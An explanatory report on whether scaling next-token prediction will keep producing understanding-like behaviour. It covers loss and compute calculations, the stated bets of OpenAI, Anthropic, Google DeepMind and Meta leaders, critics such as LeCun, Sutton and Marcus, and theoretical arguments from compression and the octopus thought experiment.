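# Will scaling next-token prediction keep producing understanding-like behaviour?

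## Next-token prediction, scale and what would count as understanding

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Developers first train them to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. The leading AI companies have spent heavily on scaling up this training, assuming that more text and computing power will keep producing behaviour that looks like understanding. Judging that assumption requires knowing how the training works, how developers measure its success, and what behaviour would count as understanding-like.

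### From prediction to a chatbot

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the task with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In the example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. If the program drew "all", the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program can produce a page of prose by repeating these steps a few hundred times.

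The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token. Words in other languages are often split into more pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

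Training on next-token prediction at this scale is called pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the steps. The parameters start at random values. The model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token using only the tokens before it. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the passage. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly so that the passage becomes more probable. The process repeats with the next passage. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next.

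Next-token prediction can teach a model more than spelling and grammar, because any regularity in the text can help with prediction. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences that are missing their last word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and naming the author of "A Room of One's Own" takes a fact about literature. Their list also includes "The professor said that", which may be followed by "he" often enough in the training text to give the model a bias about professors.

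Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. This can make it act like a chatbot. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a probable continuation, and "Darwin" is probable after that. But a base model may just as well follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would, so developers go on to post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. One part is instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as continuing to train the base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers or actions, some procedure scores them (by checking the result of a sum or running a piece of code, for example), and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science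 officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, among other things.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so a long calculation turns into a series of shorter predictions. RL can train models directly to do this by raising the probability of reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

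A chatbot's behaviour reflects both pretraining and post-training, so users can't tell from an impressive answer alone which stage was responsible.

### The loss, worked by hand

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Here each word is treated as one token, and the opening "I" is left out because no text comes before it. Suppose a model gives the other three words the following probabilities, which are invented here for the arithmetic.

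| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The three values sum to 5.992, and the loss is their average, about 2.00. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.05 to 0.10 and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the last value falls to 2.303 and the loss to 1.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, because a correct token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9.

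Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy, log-perplexity or, loosely, perplexity. Strictly, perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the sentence above it is about 7.4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. If the logarithms are taken to base 2, the summed loss is the number of bits an ideal coding scheme would need to store the text using the model's predictions, so better predictions produce a smaller file. For this reason, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

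Researchers measure the loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues held back 660 million of about 23 billion tokens.

Losses from different model families are hard to compare, partly because the models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the last word of the chocolate sentence into "choc" and "olate", and gives "choc" a probability of 0.05 and then "olate" a probability of almost 1. The sentence is as probable as before, and the sum is still 5.99. But the sum is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops from 2.00 to 1.50 with no gain in prediction. The test text matters too, since computer code and poetry are not equally predictable. A loss figure is informative mainly when compared with another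 that uses the same tokens and the same test text.

### Training compute

The usual measure of the size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple approximation gives this number:

C = 6ND

Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from a count that Kaplan and colleagues set out in 2020. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter about once and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 2N operations per token. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for all the tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, still uses the factor of 6.

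For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would take more than 1,100 years to finish, so developers spread such runs over many thousands of chips.

Kaplan and colleagues' approximation omits the compute that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, because it was small for the models they studied. They also excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, from N. The later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The approximation also excludes the compute used for post-training and abandoned experiments. These details matter little when the runs being compared differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred.

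The formula also shows that developers can use additional compute in different ways. With ten times the compute, they can train a model ten times as large on the same amount of text, a model of the same size on ten times the text, or something in between. Because D counts tokens processed, training on the same text twice doubles D without adding new text. Compute can therefore keep growing for a while after developers run out of new text.

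### What would count as understanding

Philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) decline to offer even a working definition because they think it would give only false precision. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the word covers several things: picking out what an expression refers to, grasping other people's intentions, and being able to carry out an action that someone mentions. A model might have one of these abilities and lack another.

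The bet on scaling does not need a definition of understanding, because it is a bet on behaviour. Two people who disagree about whether a machine can comprehend anything may still expect the same score on the same test. In their chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues separate the question of what understanding is from the question of how one could reliably tell whether a model has it. This section addresses only part of the second question, which is whether a model shows understanding-like behaviour, meaning that it behaves as something that understood would and continues to do so when circumstances change. No result on that question, however good, will settle whether the model comprehends anything.

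Three tests define "understanding" here, and the most familiar is success on new cases. A model that has seen "17 + 25 = 42" on a thousand web pages may simply be repeating it, but one that consistently adds random twelve-digit numbers correctly must be doing something more general. It is hard to judge whether a question is new, because training text now covers so much of what people have written that a question with new wording can still closely resemble something in the data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that to interpret a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, one should know how much the benchmark differs from the pretraining text. A correct answer is stronger evidence of understanding the less the question resembles anything in the training text.

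The next test is consistency across rewordings and related questions. Someone who knows that Lyon is south of Paris will also say that Paris is north of Lyon, and will give the same answer if the question is in French or has a spelling mistake. *Separating form and meaning* (2023) uses this kind of self-consistency to quantify how well a model understands a task. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so a researcher can detect a failure without knowing the correct answer. But the test is weak on its own, because a model could be consistently wrong about the geography of France and still pass, so its answers must also be checked for accuracy.

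The remaining test looks inside the network, for the use of a world model. Gupta and Pruthi define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the part about states into a condition that one can check. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and puts out motor commands. Let w be the real state of the living room, α(w) the camera image of it, f₁ the first part of the network's computation, and φ(w) the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a model of the floor plan if there is a simple function g, for instance a linear one, such that

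g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In words, a simple function of the network's internal activity, called a probe, recovers the robot's position. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough g could compute the position itself, and its success would then show nothing about the network. Li and colleagues add further conditions. The same kind of simple function must not be able to recover the position directly from the camera image, or else the network has learned nothing in this respect. To test whether the network uses the representation, a researcher alters the internal activity and checks whether the motor commands change to match. For a language model, text takes the place of the camera image.

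The bet is about behaviour, but looking inside a model helps us predict whether its good behaviour will carry over to cases nobody has tried. A world model is a reason to expect that it will. Li and colleagues mention a program that instead uses a table of all move sequences to predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly. It would be no use on a four-by-four board, and we should expect other lookup tables to fail on new cases too.

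World models also have limits as evidence. Gupta and Pruthi borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. An observer could track every domino and still miss the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. They make a similar point about mathematical proofs, where someone can check every step without seeing which one is crucial or why anyone would have thought of it. This is a fair objection to equating a world model with understanding. It is a weaker objection to the three tests taken together, because we can also ask a model to pick out the crucial step of an unfamiliar proof.

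### The four links of the bet

Scaling next-token prediction will keep producing understanding-like behaviour only if the inputs (parameters, text and compute) keep growing, the loss keeps falling as they grow, a lower loss brings more ability, and that ability generalises as understanding would. These conditions can fail for different reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

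If the inputs to training stop growing, it will be because developers run short of useful text, chips, electricity or money. The compute used in the largest training runs would then level off, or rise only because developers train models repeatedly on the same text. This would halt progress, but it would not be evidence of a flaw in prediction as a method.

If scaling failed at the loss, the loss on held-out text would level off above the value predicted by a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier runs, even as compute kept rising. Some flattening is inevitable because part of the loss is irreducible. After "I really like", the next word could be any of hundreds, and no model can know which one the writer chose. A plateau would count against the bet if it came early, while the text still held regularities that a better predictor could exploit.

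A lower loss does not guarantee greater ability, because the loss is an average over every token, including trivial ones such as commas. Suppose one token in a thousand-token passage is the answer to a sum. If the model goes from giving that answer a probability of 0.01 to giving it 0.90, it has in effect learned to do the sum, but the average loss on the passage falls by only 0.0045. The loss would fall by the same amount if every token became about half a per cent more probable and the model still couldn't do the sum. So the loss could in principle keep falling without any improvement in the abilities that matter. This would show up as base models with ever lower losses that do no better on tests of ability after the same post-training. The post-training has to be the same because RL can raise test scores by itself. If most of the gains came from RL, AI would still be advancing, but the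 bet on scaling next-token prediction would be failing.

Lastly, the ability might not generalise. Scores would rise on tests that resemble the training text, but larger models would keep making mistakes on unfamiliar cases, reworded questions and questions whose answers follow from one another. The bet is wrong if the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases stays the same size or widens as the loss falls. Any one model can make errors on new cases without contradicting the bet, as long as larger models make fewer of them.

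The links also affect each other. Developers pay for chips and power stations out of revenue and investment, which depend on what the models can do. If the models' ability or generalisation fell below expectations, developers would soon face a shortage of both.

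## What the labs and their critics say they are betting on

The bet on scaling comes in three versions. The boldest is that pretraining alone is enough, so a large enough model trained only to predict text will behave as if it understood what the text is about. A more cautious version is that pretraining plus reinforcement learning (RL) is enough. The most cautious is that scale is necessary but researchers must also find something new, such as a way for models to keep learning after their release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all spent as though at least the most cautious version is true, but their leaders' recent statements don't suggest that any of them is betting on pretraining alone. The companies could therefore succeed through RL even if next-token prediction alone turned out not to be enough.

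### The case for prediction alone

The best-known argument for the boldest version comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The argument is that facts about the world and the people who wrote the text shape its statistics, so a model that captures them well enough must also capture something of those facts.

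That month, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he gave the example of a model that has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word well, the model has to work out who did it. The example depends on the model being a very good predictor, since a mediocre one could do tolerably by picking the least suspicious character.

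Patel objected that a model trained to imitate people shouldn't be able to surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a very insightful and capable person would do. Even if no such person existed, he said, the model could extrapolate from the people described in its training data.

This is close to the view that prediction is enough, but even then OpenAI wasn't relying on prediction alone. ChatGPT, released the previous November, was a base model that the company had trained further with reinforcement learning, using human ratings of its answers.

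### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, still gives prediction the leading role. In his November 2026 post he writes that AI developers use many methods, but that these are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he also wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning became productive at about GPT-4's level of prediction loss, and that a further fall in loss came with "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". OpenAI greatly expanded its use of RL over the same years, so the timing doesn't show that better prediction caused these abilities.

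Pachocki was more guarded in an April 2026 podcast interview, available from The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Asked whether scaling pretraining and RL was the best route to continual learning, where models keep learning as they work, he said that OpenAI had made the most progress this way so far, that there were "certainly more ideas and steps to take", and that many improvements would simply come from scale. He said that models already learn continually in one sense, because they can pick up a new task from examples and instructions in the prompt, and that RL teaches them to do this more efficiently.

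In that interview he also made a claim closer to the boldest version. He said that even without much scaling of RL, models would be able to work on longer and longer tasks, because pretraining makes them more consistent and helps them recognise good half-finished work. One could test this by giving successive base models the same modest amount of RL. He did not suggest that pretraining on text would be enough for everything. A model doing medical research, for example, may have to run experiments and learn from the results.

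Pachocki expects progress to speed up. At the launch of GPT-5.5, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with an even plainer belief in scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, recalls a group at OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that "there's almost no end to this". The group also believed that scaling would not give a model the right values, so developers would need to work on safety separately. This second belief is about how a model behaves towards people, and doesn't imply a limit on the abilities it could gain from scaling.

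Amodei has never tied the belief to next-token prediction in particular. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he illustrated scaling with invented figures: a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He added that what developers scale changes from time to time. From 2020 to 2023 it was mainly pretraining, and in 2024 they began to scale RL on chains of thought as well. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he traced his view to a 2017 document he wrote on what he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the ingredients that matter are compute, plenty of good and varied data, long enough training, and an objective that developers can keep scaling. Next-token prediction is one such objective and RL provides another, so Amodei could still say his hypothesis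 was right if pretraining stopped helping but RL continued to work.

Anthropic also treats scale as more than a matter of compute. The leader of its Science of Scaling team, Ted Moskovitz, describes the team's job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026). The team runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before the company commits to a large training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than three times the figure worked out earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, so better methods must account for a good part of the improvement.

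Anthropic's Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone to limit AI development. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL and that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

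Both men are betting on pretraining plus RL, but their emphasis differs. Pachocki describes the other methods as making use of intelligence that pretraining has produced, while Kaplan stresses how far a model can improve with no change in its loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. It is unclear from these scores whether RL taught the later versions something new or drew out more of what they had already learned from text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a view closer to Kaplan's in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and thinks that loss misses "at least half the picture".

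### Google DeepMind and Meta

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds the most cautious version of this view. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that developers must scale current systems as far as possible. He thought the scaled-up systems would at least be a key component of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and might be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would take one or two further breakthroughs. On his company's podcast that month, he said that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation.

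Hassabis doesn't mean that pretraining has stopped working. A few weeks earlier Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, had written on X that Gemini 3's gains came from better pretraining and post-training. He said the jump from the previous version was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". One can consistently expect scaling to keep improving models and still leave something out.

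Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made his case more through spending than argument. In June 2025 Meta paid over $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory for superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Zuckerberg wrote the following month that superintelligence was in sight. When the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta said it planned to scale pretraining, RL and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, a bet it shares with OpenAI and Anthropic.

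### Sutskever's "age of research"

By the end of 2025 Sutskever had moved to the most cautious version of the bet. He had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and in November he told Patel that the "age of scaling", which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another "age of research". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) summarises his reasons. Putting more data and compute into a neural network had worked so reliably that every company did it, but the supply of text for pretraining is finite. He thought that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

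His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, doing well on hard tests and then failing at simple work. A model asked to fix a bug would introduce a second one, and when told about the second would bring back the first. He suspected that RL was part of the cause, because researchers have to choose what to train on and tend to pick tasks that resemble the tests. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for ten thousand hours, and said that a second student who did nearly as well after a hundred hours would probably have the better career.

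The bug example is now dated, because five months later Pachocki said that OpenAI was doing most of its programming with its coding agent, Codex. But Sutskever also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. A model could become an excellent programmer and still need far more practice than a person to learn anything new. He suggested that people learn so quickly because they can judge from their emotions how well they are doing, long before the final result is in. He wouldn't say how SSI plans to address this difference.

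Three days after the interview, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He was correcting the many people who had taken the interview to mean that scaling was over. Continued progress since then therefore fits his view. A model that learned unfamiliar skills from about as little experience as a person needs would be evidence against it, if its developers had only scaled up existing methods.

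### Critics who want a different foundation

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus disagree with the labs more deeply than Sutskever does, and they also disagree with one another.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist while Meta was spending heavily on language models, and for years he told students who wanted to build human-level AI not to work on them. He grants that the models are useful but says they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He also objects on theoretical grounds that errors build up as a model writes one token after another.

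LeCun argues that text carries too little information to learn the world from, and he supports this with a calculation. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through sight. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each takes in about the same amount, from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. However, children born blind come to understand the world well on a small fraction of those bytes, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

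LeCun wants to keep prediction and change what the model predicts. In the design he set out in 2022, a network watches video with parts hidden and predicts an abstract summary of each missing part. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves in the wind. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to pursue this at his own company, AMI Labs.

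Sutton helped to found the field of reinforcement learning. Supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of this lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen if it acts, that it has no goal in the world, and that it doesn't learn from unexpected events.

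Patel suggested that pretraining could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this too, arguing that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something that can turn out true or false, and that imitating text offers no such check. This seems to me the weakest part of his case. When a model practises on mathematics problems, its answers do turn out right or wrong, and the labs get their large gains from RL by starting from pretrained models. His stronger point is that a model's parameters usually stop changing once its developer releases it.

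Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data. In a June 2025 essay, he pointed out that a language model can recite the rules of chess and has read countless games, yet sometimes makes illegal moves. This suggests to him that it has no dependable model of the board. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as in ordinary computer programs. When models began to do better by writing and running code, he took this as support for his view, though the labs could count the same results as a success for scaling. Testing models with and without the ability to run code would help to separate the two explanations.

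### What the statements are worth

Almost everyone here has money or a reputation riding on being right.

| Speaker | Position, with date | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki (OpenAI) | Pretraining plus RL, with more ideas to come (2026) | OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public |
| Amodei and Kaplan (Anthropic) | Pretraining plus RL (2026) | Anthropic has filed to sell shares |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Scale, probably with one or two breakthroughs (2025) | Google sells AI models and computing |
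| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Pretraining plus RL (2026) | Meta has already made the investment |
| Sutskever (SSI) | Scale helps, but something important is missing (2025) | SSI has raised $3 billion to look for it |
| LeCun (AMI Labs) | Prediction from video in place of text (2025) | AMI Labs is building it |
| Sutton | Learning from experience (2025) | His life's work is RL, and he has worked with the AI start-up Keen Technologies |
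| Marcus | Neural networks combined with symbols (2025) | He sells books and a newsletter, and has founded AI companies |

The labs are betting the largest sums. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing when it filed for its share offering in October 2026. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI's offering in 2027. Both companies need investors to believe that more compute will bring better models. SSI has less compute than the large companies, so it needs investors to believe that ideas now matter more than compute.

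Statements that put the speaker at a disadvantage deserve more weight. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Hassabis gains little in sales by admitting that his company may still lack a breakthrough or two. Both statements are better evidence of what the speaker believes than a prediction of rapid progress made at a product launch, though neither proves that scaling will work or fail.

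Even the spending is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow. If a company can spend $200 billion for a chance at $2 trillion, it breaks even on average with a one in ten chance of success. A company that put its chances at one in five would therefore have reason to spend the same $200 billion as one that was nearly certain.

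## Theoretical arguments for and against

Spending and reputation are weak evidence that scaling will keep working, so we also need to examine the reasoning behind it. Information theory makes Sutskever's argument for prediction more precise.

### Prediction as compression

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, review the mathematics that links a model's loss to the size of a compressed file. It goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. If a model gives a whole text the probability p, the best code based on that model has a length of

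−log₂ p bits

Here p is the product of the token probabilities. For "I really like chocolate", with the probabilities given earlier, p is 0.0025 and the code takes 8.6 bits. Each doubling of p makes the code one bit shorter.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this length. The encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It keeps the stretch of the token that came first, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. After the last token, it writes down, in binary, a number from the remaining stretch. Likely tokens leave a long stretch, which takes few binary digits to locate. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the text.

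Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard program | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| Transformer with 200,000 parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
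| Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. It beat PNG (58.5%), which was designed for images, and FLAC (30.3%), which was designed for audio. Training on varied text had evidently taught it ways of finding patterns that also work on other data. Two small models trained only on Wikipedia made the images and speech larger, and the bigger of the two did worse, so more parameters did not make up for narrow training data.

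These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, so sending it with the compressed file would mean sending about 14 times as much data as the original gigabyte. But a model can be much smaller than the text it is trained on. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 0.8 trillion bytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens, at about three bytes each, take up 45 trillion. The parameters are too small to hold a copy of the text, so the model has to predict it largely from regularities.

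In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described the ideal limit of prediction, a predictor that averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. Compressing any text with this predictor takes at most ℓ bits more than compressing it with that program. If a program that modelled the processes behind the text were a million bits long, the ideal predictor would need at most a million more bits than that program, however long the text. No real computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but it shows that the goal of prediction does not itself prevent a learner from finding the process that produced the data.

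### What a hard token is worth

Suppose a web page ends with the sum 4,817 + 2,596 + 3,348 + 7,205 = 17,966, and the last three digits are one token. A model that can only estimate the total may predict "17," but must then spread its probability over 1,000 possible endings, so its loss on the last token is about 10 bits. A model that can add the units column (7 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 26) can narrow the endings to the 100 that finish in 6, which reduces the loss to 6.6 bits. If it also carries the 2 and adds the tens, the loss falls to 3.3 bits. Only a model that does the whole sum can give "966" a probability near 1, with a loss near zero.

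Suppose that one page in a thousand has such a sum and that a page is 1,000 tokens long. Learning to add then saves 10 bits per million tokens, or 0.00001 bits per token, which is too little to notice in the average loss. Over 15 trillion tokens, however, it adds up to 150 million bits, while a program for addition takes perhaps a few thousand bits to write. The saving grows with the amount of text but the length of the rule doesn't, so more data should favour rules over memorised answers. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for using its parameters wastefully, though, so this argument doesn't prove that training will find the rules.

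Adam Brown of Google DeepMind made a looser form of the argument in a debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he compared prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring produced great complexity. The comparison is partly fair, but evolution took billions of years, and the comparison doesn't help estimate how much training a network would need.

### A proof about longer stretches of text

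Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result that covers many abilities at once. Imagine a checking program that reads k tokens and looks for some kind of mistake, such as a wrong step in a calculation. Suppose it objects to the model's text more often than to genuine text, by a margin α. One can then improve the model by making the continuations that the checker rejects less probable, and this lowers the average loss by at least

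α² / 4k

With a margin of 10 percentage points and a window of 100 tokens, the formula gives 0.000025, so a serious flaw may again account for very little loss. Therefore, if a model's loss is as low as possible and making the model slightly larger would barely lower it, no checker of limited size can find much wrong with its text. This holds even if the developers don't know which checkers exist.

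The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss a network of the given size can reach, which nobody can guarantee. It applies to recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, and its bound on their running time grows exponentially with k. It also covers only continuations of text like the training text.

Cao and Vempala also give an example of text that is easy to write but that no practical model could learn to predict: "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". The writer can choose two primes and multiply them, but the model gets the product first and has to factor it, which most researchers believe is infeasible once the numbers are large enough.

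### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that even a perfect predictor of text would not understand it. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. These intentions concern things outside language. Training only on text provides the expressions without the intentions, so they argue that a system trained this way cannot learn the relation between the two.

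In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict the second person's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It can handle small talk, and when the first islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with a compliment it has seen before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

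Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on Java programs without any record of them running. They think it unreasonable to expect such a model to work out a program's output. They concede that public code contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and that a model could learn from these, but they say its developers would have to build in the ability to recognise a test. It's not clear why this would be necessary, since the expected result in a unit test is a token to predict, like the total of a sum, and working through the function is a good way to predict it.

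Bender and Koller also reject the reply that models see far more text than the octopus did. They argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that it can only memorise, but it might instead learn general rules, as a single rule for addition covers infinitely many sums. Models also learn from a wider range of text than the octopus did, including engineering manuals and advice on bears, from which they could learn a good deal about how sticks can be used.

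The objection is more convincing about reference. A model that has only ever received text can't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit, and on Bender and Koller's definition it lacks meaning however well it writes. But this report's question is about behaviour, so the relevant part of their argument is the testable prediction that the octopus in their thought experiment will eventually give wrong replies. They also allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other evidence. That exception would plausibly cover models trained on images as well as text, or by reinforcement learning on code that is executed.

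### Equal loss, different behaviour

Two models can predict the training text equally well and still respond differently to prompts unlike anything in it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show this with an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The language obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, but a model that had learned the first rule separately would still add "bb", making three of each letter. No training sentence begins with "abaa", so the training loss is the same whatever the model adds.

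Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts of eight letters. The model made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases. They then trained two more models with an extra objective that rewarded matching numbers in one and worked against them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test sentences but behaved very differently on the rule-breaking prompts.

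Even when every prompt is possible, two models' predictions can provably be arbitrarily close on average while only one of the models can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. The prompts that reveal this difference are too rare to affect the average much.

The 43.7% is also part of the reply to this objection. An untrained network scored zero, and the loss didn't favour matching numbers on these prompts, so something in the network's design or the training method must have pushed it towards the more general rule, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. The bet depends on inductive biases being good, and theorists can't yet say how good they are. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) calls the reason token prediction yields broadly useful representations "incompletely understood".

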